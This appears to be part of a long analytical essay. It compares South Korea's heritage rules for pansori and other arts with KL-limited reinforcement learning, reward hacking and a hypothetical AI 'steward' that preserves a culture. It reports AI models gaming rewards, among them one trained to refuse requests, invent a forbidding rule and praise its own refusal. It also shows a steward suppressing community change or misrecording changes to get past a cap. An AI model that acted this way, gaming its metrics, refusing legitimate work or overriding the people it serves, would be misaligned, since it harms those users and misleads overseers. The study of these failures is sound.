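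The principle of keeping the original form entered the law only in 1999, according to Jeong Sang-woo (2009) in *무형문화재 보호의 기본원칙과 법적 과제*. Officials had been thinking in these terms for much longer. In 1972, a committee member, Yu Gi-ryong, praised the schools of pansori for surviving in their original form in *판소리의 유파적 고찰*. By 2009, the regulations defined a master as someone who had learned the art in its original form and could perform it that way. The committee could cancel an art's designation if its original form was severely damaged, according to Yang (2004) in *Korean Cultural Property Protection Law with Regard to Korean Intangible Heritage*.

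In 2016 the heritage agency published research on the term "original form," and the introduction acknowledged that officials and experts had been following the principle without a clear definition. Many of them took the original to be the earliest known state, or the state at the moment of completion, while some scholars wanted it to include the changes of every later period. Unlike a palace, a story that singers have retold for generations has no date of completion. Jeong Sang-woo quotes a 1996 definition that excludes anything an individual has added through their own creativity, though in at least one art such additions were part of the tradition.

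### Pansori and its scoring sheet

That art is pansori, in which one singer tells a long story through song, speech and gesture. A drummer accompanies the singer and, like the audience, shouts encouragement. The best singers proved their mastery by creating scenes or styles of their own, called *deoneum*.

The state designated pansori in 1964, and at first it recognised singers' individual work. The designation covered only one story, *Chunhyangga*, and named different singers for their versions of different episodes. In the 1970s the state switched to recognising whole stories sung in the style of a particular lineage, a line of teachers and students. From 1976 each of the five stories in the core repertoire had its own masters, officially called holders.

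The law was only one reason for the change. Pansori had been losing its audience to *changgeuk*, a form of musical theatre derived from it. In the 1970s, a society of scholars promoted full-length performances to win back support, and one series ended in 1978 after a hundred concerts. A complete performance became the way for singers to show they had mastered a lineage.

Yates-Lu reproduces a scoring sheet for candidate holders, taken from a 2016 article by the scholar Choe Hyejin:

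| What the judges assess | Points |
|---|---|
| How far the singer retains the traditional style | 50 |
| Command of the singing style | 25 |
| Accuracy of words and rhythm | 15 |
| Expressive power of song, speech and gesture | 10 |

Tradition is also worth 50 points on the sheet for drummers. If a candidate adds a scene that makes the story funnier, the judges might reward it under expression, which is worth only ten points. They could take off far more under tradition, so a cautious candidate would leave the scene out.

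This scoring sheet is South Korea's closest equivalent to the steward's similarity score, though half the points reward skill and the judges score by ear. The Cultural Properties Committee, rather than the scores, decides the result. Its members come from many fields, and its reasoning is hard for outsiders to follow. After a call for candidates in 2013, thirteen people auditioned to become the holder of the story *Heungboga*, and the committee chose none of them.

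### What singers stopped doing

The scholar Seo Yu Seok, whom Yates-Lu cites, argues that the original-form principle made singers copy their teachers exactly, and that the emphasis on lineage ended *deoneum*. Critics call the result *sajinsori*, or "photographic sound". Record companies came to admire it. In the notes to a series of pansori albums that began in 1989, they praised the singers because their performances hardly varied between recordings.

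Whether this counts as preservation depends on what the record of the culture includes. If it lists the words and melodies of each story, a student who copies the teacher exactly scores 100%. If it also lists the custom of adding a scene, that student loses a point for not adding one. A student who does add a scene keeps that point but loses others for changing the text. No singer can leave both the repertoire and the custom unchanged, so whoever designs the score must decide which matters more. South Korea's judges chose the repertoire. Kim (2019) argues in *Designation and Operation of Intangible Cultural Properties Considering Tradition Variables of Pansori* that pansori is made up of many variables, none of which can be fixed, and that designation has influenced the art in ways that are hard to view positively.

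Choosing some lineages also harmed others. When the state picked the singer Bak Rokju as holder of *Heungboga* in 1971, it passed over five other candidates. Yates-Lu reports that only singers who had learned from Bak or her students could then become holders, although the state named one of the other five, Gang Dogeun, in 1988. Seo says that lineages without recognition gradually fell into neglect. Some provincial lineages lost students because nationally recognised masters moved to Seoul, where there were more audiences and competitions, and young singers followed them. Yates-Lu thinks blaming the law alone for this would be too extreme, since cultural activity tends to gather in big cities anyway.

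The state did recognise more than one version of pansori. Sohn Tae-do (2016) counts twelve accredited schools across the five stories. The loss of variety may have been worse in shamanism, where each ritual has its own texts, called *munseo*. Yang, a specialist in shamanism, reports that fewer shamans wanted to learn the undesignated texts, because people assumed that the designated rituals were the originals and the others were mistaken. Some of those texts were dying out. The state had certified one version without suppressing the others, but students thought the others less worth years of study.

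The singing changed despite all this copying. *Heungboga* belongs to pansori's Eastern School, known for a commanding tone and hammered phrase endings. The scholar Lee Gyu Ho found that Bak Rokju's recordings were already somewhat softer than those of an earlier master, and that her successors had lost the essence of the style. Seo sees no problem with this, because he thinks the original form survives in the text of the story and the music may vary with the artist. Anyone who wants Bak Rokju's exact style, he says, can learn it from her recordings. The judges either missed the change or accepted it. An AI that compared recordings note by note would detect every softened ending, so it could enforce the rule much more strictly than the committee did.

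### Originals made for the judges

The baseline was often recent. In the colonial period, Bak Rokju helped found a society of singers that was willing to adapt pansori to keep its audience, and she also changed the story she was later chosen to preserve. In *Heungboga*, a poor man called Heungbo mends a swallow's broken leg. The swallow brings him seeds, and the gourds that grow from them make him rich. In the last part, his greedy brother Nolbo opens gourds of his own. Singers had dropped this part by the early twentieth century, and Bak Rokju re-created it decades later. Some critics say that the version her student passed on is therefore not the true original. Her new ending made the story more faithful to performances from before the cut but less faithful to those from her youth.

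Ganggangsullae, a combination of dance, song and play, shows how far the process could go. Women used to perform it under the full moon for as long as they liked, stopping to joke or singing whatever came to mind. Bak Byeongcheon, from a family of shamans on the island of Jindo, reorganised it into a formal thirty-minute piece because the old way would not have looked beautiful at the 1972 National Folk Arts Contest. Yates-Lu quotes him later calling the result "my composition". Bak expected that someone might one day research the old style and bring it back.

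Most of the contest's judges sat on the Cultural Properties Committee, and performers saw success at the contest as a route to official designation. At the 1963 contest, a judge called for keeping the original form unchanged and also for more variety, better timing and tidier texts. Critics point out that once the state had fixed an original, nobody could correct it, even if research later showed that people had once performed the art differently. So the rule could preserve Bak Byeongcheon's arrangement rather than the women's older practice. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, added Ganggangsullae to its heritage list in 2009.

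Yang describes something similar in village rituals that had not been designated, which shamans altered to impress committee members who might be in the audience. Researchers assessing rituals paid attention to their artistry and didn't discuss their religious meaning, and in designated rituals spectacle began to displace religion. This is an example of Goodhart's law in a system that was supposed to prevent change. Officials wanted old rituals but could reward only what looked old and impressive to them, so performers made the rituals look that way.

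### What the system saved

The critics mostly agree that the law did a lot of good. Yates-Lu calls it "unquestionably successful" in helping many arts survive that might otherwise have died. Jeong Sang-woo credits it with reviving traditions that Japanese colonial policy had broken. When Yang wrote in 2004, the state had designated 109 arts, with 215 holders and 2,458 certified master artists below them. State support included free health insurance for masters and their families, help with weddings and funerals, and credits towards a university degree. Ye wanted to raise the standing of people whom other Koreans despised, and the title he popularized, "living human treasure", is now official.

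The original-form rule's contribution to this success is less clear, because stipends, teaching centres and prestige would have attracted students under almost any rule about how they should sing. A defender of the rule could argue that the state needed some standard. Without one, the money might have gone to whatever drew the largest crowds, which in the 1960s was changgeuk, and pansori could have disappeared into it. This is a good reason to require singers to know the old repertoire, but a weaker reason to give half the points to sameness.

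The decline of undesignated arts doesn't settle the matter either. They probably declined both because they lacked state help and because designation drew students away from them.

### From original form to typical form

In 2003 UNESCO recognised pansori as a masterpiece of humanity's heritage. In the same year it adopted a convention on living heritage, which South Korea joined in 2005. The convention defines heritage as the practices and skills that communities recognise as their own and constantly recreate as their surroundings and history change. Unlike South Korea's rule, it has no principle of keeping the original form.

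South Korea changed the rule in 2016, when a separate act for intangible heritage came into force. The act replaced the original form with the *jeonhyeong*, or "typical form", meaning the essential characteristics that give an art its value. A singer may now change anything that isn't essential. In effect, the law allows a tolerance band, an amount of change that carries no penalty, but doesn't specify its width. Oh reports that critics find the idea unclear for this reason.

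The phrase "typical form" is hard to apply to *Heungboga* because it doesn't specify which characteristic is essential. If it is the Eastern School's hammered endings, as Lee Gyu Ho's criticism suggests, then Bak Rokju's successors have already gone too far. If it is the text, as Seo thinks, they have kept to the typical form and could change the music further. The essence of pansori could also be that masters add scenes of their own, and then the students who copied most exactly have departed from it. Looking for an essence at all comes close to the fixed-trait view of culture that many philosophers reject.

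The answer therefore depends on who decides. The 2016 act left the definition of typical form to a presidential decree, which left it open to debate among scholars and officials. The act also listed cultivating national identity among its basic principles. Oh concludes that in the end the state determines what the heritage is worth. If a community's idea of its festival differed from the ministry's, the ministry could protect what the community considered the wrong part.

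Two later reforms brought the law closer to the convention. In 2022 the legislature added the "heritage community", a group that shares a heritage and voluntarily practises and passes it on. The National Heritage Act, which took effect in 2024, defines intangible heritage as something communities constantly recreate. But typical form remains the standard for preserving it, and legal recognition doesn't by itself give a community's members a vote on what is essential.

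Jeong Sang-woo had warned in 2009 that a separate law would achieve little if it only replaced the original form with another symbolic principle. In his view, officials could have applied the existing principle more flexibly without a new law. He suggested they identify an art's core elements when they designated it, publish the records, and let experts keep reassessing them. His proposal would have allowed the baseline to be corrected, which would have helped the women of Ganggangsullae.

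### Has practice changed?

In October 2018, Yates-Lu reported "little to no visible difference" in how pansori was treated before and after the 2016 law. Experimental work still took place outside the official system. It was early to judge, since the law was less than three years old and pansori singers train for much longer. Yates-Lu did find signs of change in newly designated arts. The designation of the folk song *Arirang*, for example, covers popular versions that would not previously have counted as traditional.

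Oh's more recent account suggests that the state has changed mainly by adding new kinds of heritage. Between 2016 and August 2024, the state designated 26 items. Nineteen of them, including kimchi making, traditional wrestling and the major holidays, have no official holder because so many people practise them. Because there is no master to imitate, nobody can impose one family's way of making kimchi as the original. The state funds projects for these items instead of paying individuals.

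In December 2020 the heritage agency also gave such customs their own scoring system, which dropped the points for continuity of form and for technical or artistic quality. It raised the points for contributing to a community's identity from 10 to 15, and for how actively people pass the custom on from 5 to 15. For other arts, including music, the general system still gives 5 points out of 100 for continuity of form and 5 for contributing to cultural diversity and creativity. The agency uses these points to decide whether an art deserves designation, whereas the older pansori sheet graded individual singers, so the fall from 50 to 5 doesn't measure how much freedom singers have gained.

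The clearest evidence for pansori itself is who becomes a holder. The last holder of *Heungboga* died in 2017, and in June 2020 the agency recognised Jeong Sun-im and Lee Nan-cho as new holders. Park, in *Gyeongju Jeong Sun-im, Recognized Holder of National Intangible Cultural Property 'Pansori (Heungboga)'*, reports that Jeong inherited Bak Rokju's lineage and celebrates the preservation of the Eastern School style. Go, in *Jeonbuk Inancho Myungchang Recognized as Holder of National Intangible Cultural Property*, reports that the agency chose Lee for her ability to pass the art on, the conditions she had for doing so, and her contribution to teaching it. Neither set of reasons includes anything the singer had added to the story.

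Provincial governments also choose holders. North Jeolla, where Go reports that Lee Nan-cho works, invited candidates for *Heungboga* and *Chunhyangga* in 2025. Its plan for that year has no separate score for retaining the traditional style. In the final round, judges give up to 40 points for practical skill, 20 for understanding the art's history and content, 20 for teaching ability, and the rest for facilities and commitment. On paper, this is a large change from the earlier scoring sheet, which gave half the points to tradition. However, a separate notice sets the standard of skill for each art, and a judge who thinks a skilled singer sounds like the teacher could use those 40 points just as the earlier judges used their 50.

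Lineage also still matters. The province's 2024 plan told local officials to check each candidate's line of teachers before forwarding an application, and warned that a false claim could lead to prosecution and loss of the title. A singer with a distinguished lineage can still innovate, as Bak Rokju did. The reform will have taken effect in pansori when a committee recognises a new holder partly for a scene that the singer's teacher never sang.

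## Reinforcement learning with a limit on distance from a trusted model

South Korea's "typical form" lets singers change their art but doesn't specify by how much. AI developers often use a limit they can calculate. When they train a language model to earn higher rewards, they penalise it for behaving differently from an earlier version they trust. This is the best-studied form of bounded change in AI.

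In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model makes mistakes, especially on answers unlike those it was trained on, and the language model tends to learn to produce answers that score highly because of those mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using an AI judge's scores as the reward. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal, and other AI judges also gave these answers high scores.

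To make this less likely, developers keep the model close to a reference policy. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and the reference policy is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for staying close to it: the reward model learned from answers like the reference policy's, and the language in those answers is reasonably good.

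### Penalties and budgets

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the trained policy and Q the reference policy, it is

Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. The unit is the nat.

Suppose a model translates foreign songs for a small community. The reference version declines 10% of requests, and training raises this to 50%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats. If the trained model declined every request, the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The formula ignores what the two outcomes are, so the divergence would also be 0.51 nats if training raised the share of requests accepted from 10% to 50%.

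Developers can use this number in two ways. A penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, like the penalty in the Sushi environment. A hard budget leaves the reward alone but forbids any policy beyond a set distance. For the penalty, *GARDO* (2025) gives the best policy in closed form:

P(x) = Q(x) × exp(R(x) / β) / Z

Here R(x) is the reward for output x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

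If declining a song earns one point more than translating it, and the reference version declines 10% of requests, the model declines 23% with β at 1 and 86% with β at 0.25. A large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty, even for something the reference version would do once in a million requests, such as jamming a foreign radio station. With β at 0.1, the model jams the station about 2% of the time if jamming earns one point more than anything else, and 99.8% of the time if it earns two points more.

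In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a penalty for distance from a trusted model. Once the model found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, but when they raised the penalty, the model never started learning. They switched to a hard limit on that distance.

A penalty does limit the distance if the reward has a maximum. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a model starts at the reference policy with an average reward of s, idealised training can't move it further than (1 − s)/β from that policy. If s is 0.6 and β is 10, the limit is 0.04 nats, which means no outcome's probability can change by more than about 14 percentage points. A similarity score also has a maximum, so penalising a steward's distance from a trusted policy would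 limit that distance in the same way.

### Keeping unlikely actions unlikely

KL divergence is most useful for preventing actions the reference policy would almost never take. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, any positive probability in the new policy makes the divergence infinite, so no finite limit permits the action. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a measure that adds up differences in probability. Under that measure, a rise from 0% to 5% counts the same as a rise from 10% to 15%, so a model could use all of its permitted change on actions that a trusted person would never take.

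For actions that are rare but possible, the protection depends on the size of the budget. With 0.51 nats per request, the translator could decline half the songs but jam the radio at most about 5% of the time. A rate of 0.1% might be tolerable where 5% is not, but getting near it would take a budget of about 0.01 nats, which would leave the model little room to improve at anything else.

### Why a small budget can still allow extreme behaviour

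The guarantee assumes that the reference policy is trustworthy. For language models, developers trust the people whose writing the model learned from, and the reference policy only imitates them. Cohen and colleagues show how a trained model can be close to the imitation but far from the people. Suppose the people never jam the radio, but the imitation gives it a 1% chance because its training data doesn't rule it out. By the usual measure, the imitation is good, only 0.01 nats off. A trained model that also jams the radio 1% of the time is at zero distance from the imitation but at infinite distance from the people.

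An imitator can't rule out such possibilities in a new situation, because it has no record of what people do there. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to those that take less code. For any explanation that fits the record, there is a slightly longer one in which people behave the same way until some event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. The record contains no evidence against the longer explanation, because the event hasn't happened yet.

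Suppose the extra instruction takes 20 bits of code. The imitator then assigns the longer explanation about a millionth of the weight of the original. When the event happens, a model that always follows the reward-maximising branch moves about 20 bits, or 14 nats, from the imitator. This distance is added only once, however long the model goes on maximising reward and however safely the people behaved. To prevent this behaviour, developers would need a tight limit on the model's total distance from the imitator over its whole lifetime. More training data would hardly help, because there is always some fairly simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that no dataset contains.

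Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so they also tried a real one, the language model Mixtral. In a text conversation, one copy of Mixtral played a student. A trained agent, with another copy as its reference policy, played the teacher. The agent's reward was a sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation was 256 tokens (pieces of words) long, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

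With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because after several empty lines Mixtral itself was likely to produce more. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee silence, but it used almost all of them to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

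Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the transcripts. It preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85%. It also preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat one 82% of the time, so the tighter budget helped.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents moved further from real teachers than their budgets suggested. In longer conversations, the same total budget allowed less divergence per token, but the 10-nat agents left about the same share of turns empty as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share. An agent can therefore switch once, early on, to completely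 different behaviour and still have a low average rate of change.

The experiment shows that, under a modest limit on distance from the trusted model, a model can reach a simple pattern and then stay in it while adding little further distance. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is not a catastrophe and the experiment did not test the theory's assumption that near-maximal reward has a short description.

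Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It would keep a set of plausible explanations of people's behaviour and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If even one explanation rules out people jamming the radio, jamming gets zero probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the model uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, any policy within the allowed distance of this reference is also within that distance of people's actual behaviour. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this reference policy.

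### When the reward is wildly wrong

Even a perfect reference policy may not be enough if the reward model sometimes makes enormous mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its frequency falls more slowly than any exponential curve as error size increases. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no distance from the reference, with no gain in quality.

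Suppose the reference policy's chance of producing an answer that scores above t is 1 in t³. Answers scoring above 1,000 then occur once in a billion. If training raises this to one in a hundred, the average score rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Training could instead raise the frequency of answers scoring above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000. That also adds at least 10 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats, so the model has to change less to exploit a more extreme scoring error.

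If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, this doesn't happen, and loosening the penalty makes the answers better. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for an input that one of the models badly overrated. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, and would have required a divergence of more than 13 nats from the trusted model. They didn't search every possible input, and they expect that in practice the errors do depend on quality. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell with more training, which light tails and independent errors would not explain.

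Because a similarity score has a maximum, a steward could gain only from ordinary errors, such as the lullabies missing from its record.

### Other limits on distance

When training makes a very rare action somewhat less rare, KL divergence increases only a little, while chi-squared divergence increases much more. Chi-squared divergence is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the trained policy's actions, minus 1, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of action x under the trained policy and the trusted model.

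| Change in an action's probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for a chi-squared limit. Suppose the designers' reward has a correlation of r with the true one under the reference policy. Then, measured in standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

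(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where g is the gain in the designers' reward. With r at 0.8 and χ² at 4, a gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of 0.75, while a gain of 1 guarantees nothing.

They also changed what the limit measures. The usual limit compares only the actions two policies take, while theirs also compares the situations the policies end up in. In a simulation of diabetes care, the reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. The reference policy scored −72.6 on patient health, where higher is better, and training with no limit lowered the score to −599. A limit on actions alone gave about the same score as the reference. A limit that included situations gave −48.9 using KL and −47.6 using chi-squared,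 so most of the improvement came from including situations.

There is little evidence that chi-squared is better for language models. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, the chi-squared version scored 16.94, the KL version 16.81, and the reference 16.37. A chi-squared limit can also prevent nearly all improvement. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that training a model to imitate only its own successes amounts to improving it under such a limit, with the size of the limit determined by the data. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, a model that starts by choosing between them at random improves its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. This method never makes the model worse, but here it achieves 1% of the possible gain.

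Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write summaries and repeatedly picked the ones the reward model scored highest. They then trained the reward model to lower those scores as far as people's recorded preferences allowed. Without a limit on distance, summaries from a policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat human-written ones only 7.2% of the time. Summaries from a policy trained on the pessimistic model won 40.8% of the time, despite that policy's KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference. The ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did about as well, at 40.2%, while the policy stayed within 9.2 nats. The policies had only about a billion parameters each, but the result shows that a good policy can be far from the reference.

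### What limiting drift leaves unsolved

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that every leading language model used KL regularisation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers have since dropped it, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Liu and colleagues left it out because it hadn't improved their results. They did limit how far each update could move the model, but hundreds of small updates still led it into reward hacking.

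Staying close to the reference model can also make a model worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made the model exploit its checker less often. A stronger KL penalty pulled it back towards its old mix of honest and exploitative answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a system is. A small change can make a nearby exploit much more common, while a large one may stay within the range where the score is accurate. In one commercial system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23% to 80% by using vocabulary the judge favoured, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still recommend limiting drift, but only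 together with changes to the reward, since weaker optimisation doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. In a hypothetical second world, the checker accepts the same answers, but some of the right ones are wrong and some of the wrong ones are right. The rewards, the training record and the distance from the reference are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only this information must make the same changes in both. If it removes errors in one, it removes correct answers in the other. To avoid this, the method needs someone to check a sample of answers and report which are correct.

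Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect information of this kind by asking people to compare the trained agent's behaviour with the reference policy's. They then correct the reward mainly where it was too high. Their method is meant for cases where the reference policy is not good enough to stay close to.

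### How far the comparison with a culture goes

Something similar to the swapped worlds can happen in communities. Suppose the share of families in one community who marry off their daughters at fourteen falls from 50% to 10%. In another, the share who teach their children the old songs also falls from 50% to 10%. Any distance computed from those percentages is the same in both cases, and so is the reward for reversing the change. A tighter limit would restrict both changes more. As in the stories of Bob and the AI trainer, somebody has to judge which change was bad.

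The comparison fails because the limit in training restricts the model's own behaviour, whereas a steward can raise its score only by influencing other people. Nobody loses any freedom when a language model keeps writing like its earlier version, and the people who talk to it can change as they like.

A designer could borrow the training method and limit how far the steward's own conduct departs from that of trusted human caretakers. If the caretakers never jammed a broadcast or closed a road, the steward would be unlikely to start. This seems better than leaving the steward unrestricted. But if the reward were still the similarity score, the steward would have a reason to do more of the things caretakers sometimes do that discourage change, such as declining to translate a song. The limit would also be weakest in situations that no caretaker had faced, which are common in a changing community.

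As in the diabetes simulation, many small refusals could add up to a large effect that a limit on actions would miss. Laidlaw and colleagues' solution is to include the resulting situations in the limit, which here would mean including the state of the community. The steward would then have a reason to keep the members on the course they would have taken under the caretakers.

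## The worked example with tolerance bands and rate limits

KL budgets in AI training limit how far a model moves from a trusted one, but not how much a community may change around the steward. A designer might therefore write an allowance for community change into the steward's objective. The allowance could be a total amount of change that carries no penalty (a tolerance band) or an amount per year (a rate limit). The steward's community has 200 recorded items and about one changes each year, so the effect of each rule is easy to work out.

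Telling the steward that 20 changes are acceptable gives it no reason to accept any if it still earns half a point for every item it keeps unchanged. The designer also has to stop rewarding similarity beyond what the limit requires. Suppose the steward gets full marks while the community stays within the limit and loses marks only when the community exceeds it.

### A band of 20 changes

The tolerance band requires that at least 90% of the items have never changed. If the steward leaves the community alone, the expected share of unchanged items after T years is 0.995^T, which falls to 90% after about 21 years, though chance could move that date by several years. From then on, any change would break the limit, so the steward has to stop contact, innovation and dissent, just as it would have done in year one without the band.

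The band has delayed the freeze by about a generation. Wider bands delay it longer, by 45 years if 80% of the items must survive and by 138 years if half must. No fixed band delays it forever, because a community that keeps changing will eventually change nearly everything on the list.

The first changes to arrive use up the allowance, whatever they are. By the steward's figures, about eight of the 20 would come from innovation, eight from contact and four from dissent. New slang for "money" uses as much of the allowance as ending a cruel punishment. Members who understood the rule would have a reason to push their reforms through early, before other people's fashions filled the band, and people born after year 21 would have no say in what changed.

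If a designer scored endpoint similarity, which compares only the final state with the starting one, members would have a little more room to change, because reviving a lapsed custom would free a place for a new one. They could keep changing indefinitely as long as they brought back something old each time. A steward short of places would therefore have a reason to choose what came back.

### A cap on changes per year

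A rate limit renews the allowance every year, so it never runs out. It counts every change, including a second change to the same item, which keeps the community's average at one a year. If changes happen independently of one another, the yearly totals follow the Poisson distribution. With an average of λ changes a year, the chance of exactly k changes is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ at 1, the chances are:

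| Changes in a year | Share of years |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| One | 36.8% |
| Two | 18.4% |
| Three | 6.1% |
| Four or more | 1.9% |

A cap of one change a year would hold change below its normal rate, even though that rate is also one a year. Two or more changes occur in about 26% of years, and in each of those years the steward has to stop all but the first. Unused allowance from years without changes doesn't carry over, so over fifty years the cap would let through about 32 of an expected 50 changes.

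The designer could let unused changes carry over to later years. The steward would then prevent only about five of the 50. But a steward with plans of its own could save up its allowance and make ten years' worth of changes in a month.

Assuming that changes are independent also favours the cap. Suppose the community changes only through upheavals, such as a religious conversion, that each alter 15 items at once and happen about every 15 years. The average is still one change a year, but even a cap of three a year would block every upheaval. The steward could permit a conversion in instalments of three practices a year for five years, but people rarely convert that gradually.

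If changes are independent, a cap of three changes a year would require the steward to suppress change in only about one year in 53. The steward would still have to monitor the community every year, because it can't know in advance whether a fourth change will come. Loosening a cap therefore reduces suppression much faster than it reduces surveillance.

### Steering within the cap

The loose cap is the most attractive of these rules as long as the steward has no other aim. But suppose its operator also rewards it for cutting the cost of schooling, which is cheaper in the national language with the national curriculum. The steward could replace three items a year with their national equivalents and stay within the limit, and after 67 years it would have replaced all 200.

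Undirected change over the same 67 years would leave 71% of the items as they were. Part of the difference is speed, since the steward makes three changes a year and the community made one. But three undirected changes a year would still leave 36% unchanged. Many of those changes would hit items that had already changed, while the steward changes only items that haven't.

The members' own changes count towards the same cap. If they keep making about one a year, the steward can make only two a year and needs about a century to finish. Suppressing the members' changes would save it about 33 years. So a cap meant to leave room for cultural change gives a steward with its own aim a reason to suppress the changes members would make themselves.

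Combining the cap with the band would stop the replacement early but wouldn't return the choice to the members. The steward could use up the whole band in seven years with changes it preferred and then freeze the result.

### A required minimum

A rule requiring at least one change a year would forbid a complete freeze, but a steward that still earns points for similarity would have reason to change only the item that matters least. It could switch the colour of the ribbons at the autumn festival, for example, from red to blue one year and back to red the next. A score that counts items that have never changed would then stay at 99.5%, while endpoint similarity would return to 100% every second year.

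The designer might refuse to count repeated changes to the same item. If the list contains 50 trivial items, the steward can then comply for 50 years by changing one of them each year. In year 51 it has to change something people care about, even if nobody wants the change. Weighting the items by importance would make changing ribbons count for little, but somebody would have to set the weights, and the steward would then look for the item whose weight most exaggerated its importance.

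The designer wanted members to be free to change things, and none of these repairs addresses that. A community's count for the year is zero whether nobody wanted a change or the steward prevented changes. At the community's natural rate of change, about 37% of years would need a change made just to satisfy the rule.

### Why the steward goes to the limit

In most of these cases the steward ends up exactly at the limit. This follows from the shape of its objective. If the reward is linear in the number of changes x, it has the form

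a + c × x

where c is the value of one more change to the steward. If c is negative, the best x is the smallest one permitted, and if c is positive, it is the largest. Only when c is zero does nothing push the steward to one end or the other. A similarity score makes c negative, so the steward makes the required minimum of changes, or none if there is no minimum. The cheap-schooling steward has a positive c, so it makes the maximum.

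In economics, a limit's shadow price is the amount an optimiser would gain if the limit were loosened by one unit. Under the required minimum, with a rule that bars repeats, each extra compulsory change lowers a similarity-scored steward's score by half a point, so the minimum's shadow price is half a point per change. A limit that doesn't affect the best plan has a shadow price of zero.

The value of raising the limit can depend on where the limit is. Suppose a steward makes the most useful changes first, so that x changes a year gain it 6x − x² points. One change brings 5 points, two bring 8, three bring 9, and four bring only 8. Raising the limit from one to two is therefore worth 3 points, and raising it from two to three is worth 1. Raising it further is worth nothing, because the steward would make only three changes even if the limit were five.

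A designer could get the same behaviour from a penalty on each change as from a cap. If the penalty is between one and three points, this steward makes exactly two changes. The shadow price also indicates where to expect cheating. Under a cap of one, the steward would gain three points by getting a second change past the count, for example by recording two changes as one.

In two other cases, the steward doesn't press against the limit. A steward that is indifferent inside the band has no reason to prefer 95% to 92%, so the community drifts freely until the band is nearly full. But if a quiet community takes even slightly less effort to monitor, and the steward counts that effort, c is no longer zero and the freeze starts on the first day. The Sushi environment had the same weakness.

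The other case is a steward that can't react instantly, so it keeps a safety margin. Suppose suppression takes a year to work and the steward wants less than a 1% chance of exceeding 20 changes. It has to start suppressing changes when the count reaches 16, because the chance of more than four changes in the following year is below 1%, while the chance of more than three is above it. The freeze then begins after about 17 years instead of 21 and most likely leaves a few allowed changes unused. A stricter penalty for exceeding the band would widen the margin and bring the freeze forward.

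The outcome of each rule therefore depends on what else the steward wants:

| Rule | Still rewarded for similarity | Indifferent within the limit | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band of 20 changes | Freezes at once | Freezes after about 21 years | Chooses the 20 changes, then freezes |
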